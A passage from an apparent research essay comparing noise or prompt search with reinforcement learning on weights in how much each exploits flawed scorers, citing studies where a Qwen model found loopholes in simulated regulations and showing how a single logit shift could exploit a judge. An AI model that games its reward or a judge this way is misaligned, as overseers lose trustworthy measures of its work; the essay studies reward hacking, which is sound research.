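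In practice, the two methods differed greatly. Reinforcement learning on the weights of a four-step image generator raised the optimized score (either the Aesthetic Score or a measure of how well the image file compresses). But the images became much less varied, and their ImageReward scores, which the training hadn't used, fell substantially. Optimizing the noise raised the same scores and preserved more of the variety and ImageReward. Shin and colleagues plotted quality against the optimized score, so the advantage doesn't come merely from stopping at a lower score, as it could have when MIRA beat DNO.

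The same pattern held for text and proteins. For text, the score was a classifier's probability that a passage was about a given topic. Optimizing the noise raised it from 0.14 to 0.94 and left the text about as fluent and varied as before. Fine-tuning achieved smaller gains and made the text repetitive. For proteins, the score was higher for a more varied mix of structural elements. After reinforcement learning on the weights, none of the generated structures was designable, meaning that no amino acid sequence could plausibly fold into any of them. With optimized noise, far more of the structures were designable.

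This is good evidence that optimizing noise can exploit a scorer less than some kinds of fine-tuning do, but freezing the weights may not be the whole reason. The worst results came from Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method built for generators that take many steps. The noise network also used a different update rule, and when Shin and colleagues trained it with one closer to Flow-GRPO's, it needed more scored outputs to reach the same score. A better update rule for the generator's weights might therefore narrow the gap. A similar doubt applies to Eyring and colleagues' comparison on SANA-Sprint.

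### Finding loopholes in simulated regulations

In one part of a study of language models, reinforcement learning also found more exploits than frozen-weight methods, but these exploits were loopholes in rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 on real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved the same loopholes to fictional worlds.

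In each system, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote plans to earn as many points as possible. Gemini 3 Flash translated each plan into actions and calculated the points it earned. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against that loophole to the Qwen model's instructions, so the model had to look for another.

One system rewarded a traveller for reaching a destination cheaply. After reinforcement learning, the model proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also proposed taking only hand luggage, because checked bags would continue to the final stop. Nobody had asked it to look for loopholes. The full plan matched nine of the ten amendments that Liu and colleagues had removed.

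Every method could generate 60 plans per system. Reinforcement learning updated the model's weights after every six plans, while the other methods left them frozen. Best-of-n generated all 60 plans in one round, iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of closed loopholes, and an evolutionary search combined and altered the best plans so far. The table gives the average share of known loopholes that each method found.

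| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning had a clear lead only on the real regulations. It roughly tied with evolutionary search on the planted loopholes, and two of the frozen-weight methods beat it in the fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues suggest that a method that keeps adapting does better on real regulations because they have several interacting weaknesses, whereas the artificial systems have little left to exploit once a method has found the planted weakness.

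The study also reports that, in a single system about social media engagement, reinforcement learning earned about 25 times as many points as the best plan from iterative prompting, which earned 720. Liu and colleagues describe a social media scoring rule that gives one point per thousand views, so a plan that the simulator predicts will spread widely can earn a very high score. Wahi warns against treating the 25-fold gap as a general measure of how much more reinforcement learning exploits its reward.

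None of the frozen-weight methods in this study was a prompt optimizer like GEPA. Iterative prompting changed the instructions only by adding rules against loopholes it had already found. The evolutionary search borrowed its method from a prompt optimizer called EvoPrompt, but it rewrote plans instead of prompts. The results on real regulations show that updating the weights can find more loopholes than these searches do with the same number of plans. They don't compare how often a model would exploit the rules after weight training with how often it would after prompt search, once both had reached the same score.

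Liu and colleagues also added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning in three of the real systems. The model found 70% of the loopholes without the penalty and between 67% and 73% with it, depending on its strength. Making the point deductions in the rules 20 times as large also did little. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of them.

### Prompt search on ordinary tasks

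Direct comparisons of prompt search and reinforcement learning mostly measure how well each raises a score. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA, a prompt search method, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on six tasks, including question answering, instruction following and mathematics. The model averaged 45.2 before optimization, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used 3,936 on average. GRPO scored higher on one of the two mathematics tests, with 38% to GEPA's 32%.

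Some of GEPA's advantage may come from its written feedback, since GRPO learns only from the score.

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) matched or beat GEPA with an even simpler search, in which a teacher model reads the results and repeatedly revises a single prompt. The advantage over GEPA grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games, GRPO performed better on some tasks that were less suited to prompt optimization.

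These task scores can't separate real improvements from exploits. A method that raises the score quickly is better if the scorer is accurate, but if the scorer has an error that is easy to describe, the method may also find that error sooner. A stronger teacher could also find it sooner, since it would be better at working out from the feedback what the scorer rewards.

Prompt search and reinforcement learning are also likely to find different exploits, because prompt search compares the average scores of different prompts, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, compares different responses to the same prompt. In the *p1* experiments, prompt search on ten mathematics questions worked better when the prompts differed more in average reward.

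If an exploit appears in 1% of responses whatever the prompt says, it helps every prompt equally and gives a prompt search no basis for choosing between them. GRPO can reward the responses that contain the exploit and make them common. Prompt search has the advantage when the model almost never uses an exploit until told to. A prompt optimizer can write that instruction in one step, while reinforcement learning may never sample a response that uses the exploit, leaving it nothing to reward.

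A controlled test would optimize prompts and weights against the same flawed scorer, stop both at the same score and have people rate the answers. None of these studies did that. Biddulph and Carroll's experiment can't show which method produces more exploits either, because they deliberately compared prompted and trained models that exploited the reward about equally often.

### Whether fewer adjustable numbers give protection

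Input search usually adjusts far fewer numbers than weight training does, so it might seem to have less room for exploits. Steering vectors are a useful test of this because they lie between an input and a weight. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's internal activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. As with a prompt, the developer supplies it at run time and can remove it without changing the stored weights.

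Mathematically, it can also be a weight change. Suppose the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called a bias. With steering vector v, the layer calculates

$$W(h+v)+b=Wh+(b+Wv)$$

Adding a steering vector v to a linear layer's input is the same as changing the layer's bias from b to b + Wv, and the bias is one of the model's weights. In a model whose vectors have 4,000 entries, a steering vector has 4,000 adjustable numbers, while a soft prompt of 20 vectors has 80,000. Steering therefore has the smaller search space, even though it is closer to weight training.

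Changing even one number can greatly alter a model's behaviour. A language model gives every possible token a raw score before choosing one. Adding x to a token's raw score multiplies its odds by eˣ, so adding 13.8 raises a one-in-a-million chance to about 50%. If a judge overrates answers that begin with that token, training this one number is enough to exploit the judge.

Limiting a method to a subset of the policies it could otherwise reach can't make its worst case worse, but that subset may still include the worst exploit. The limit can also lead a search to worse outputs than it would otherwise find, as it did in Wahi's example with the common-error scorer.

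Two of the language-model comparisons restricted the weight training. Liu and colleagues and Agrawal and colleagues both used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, Liu and colleagues' setting would train 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or 1.6%. Liu and colleagues didn't include full weight training in their comparison, so the restriction may have prevented some exploits, but their model still found 61.3% of the loopholes in real regulations.
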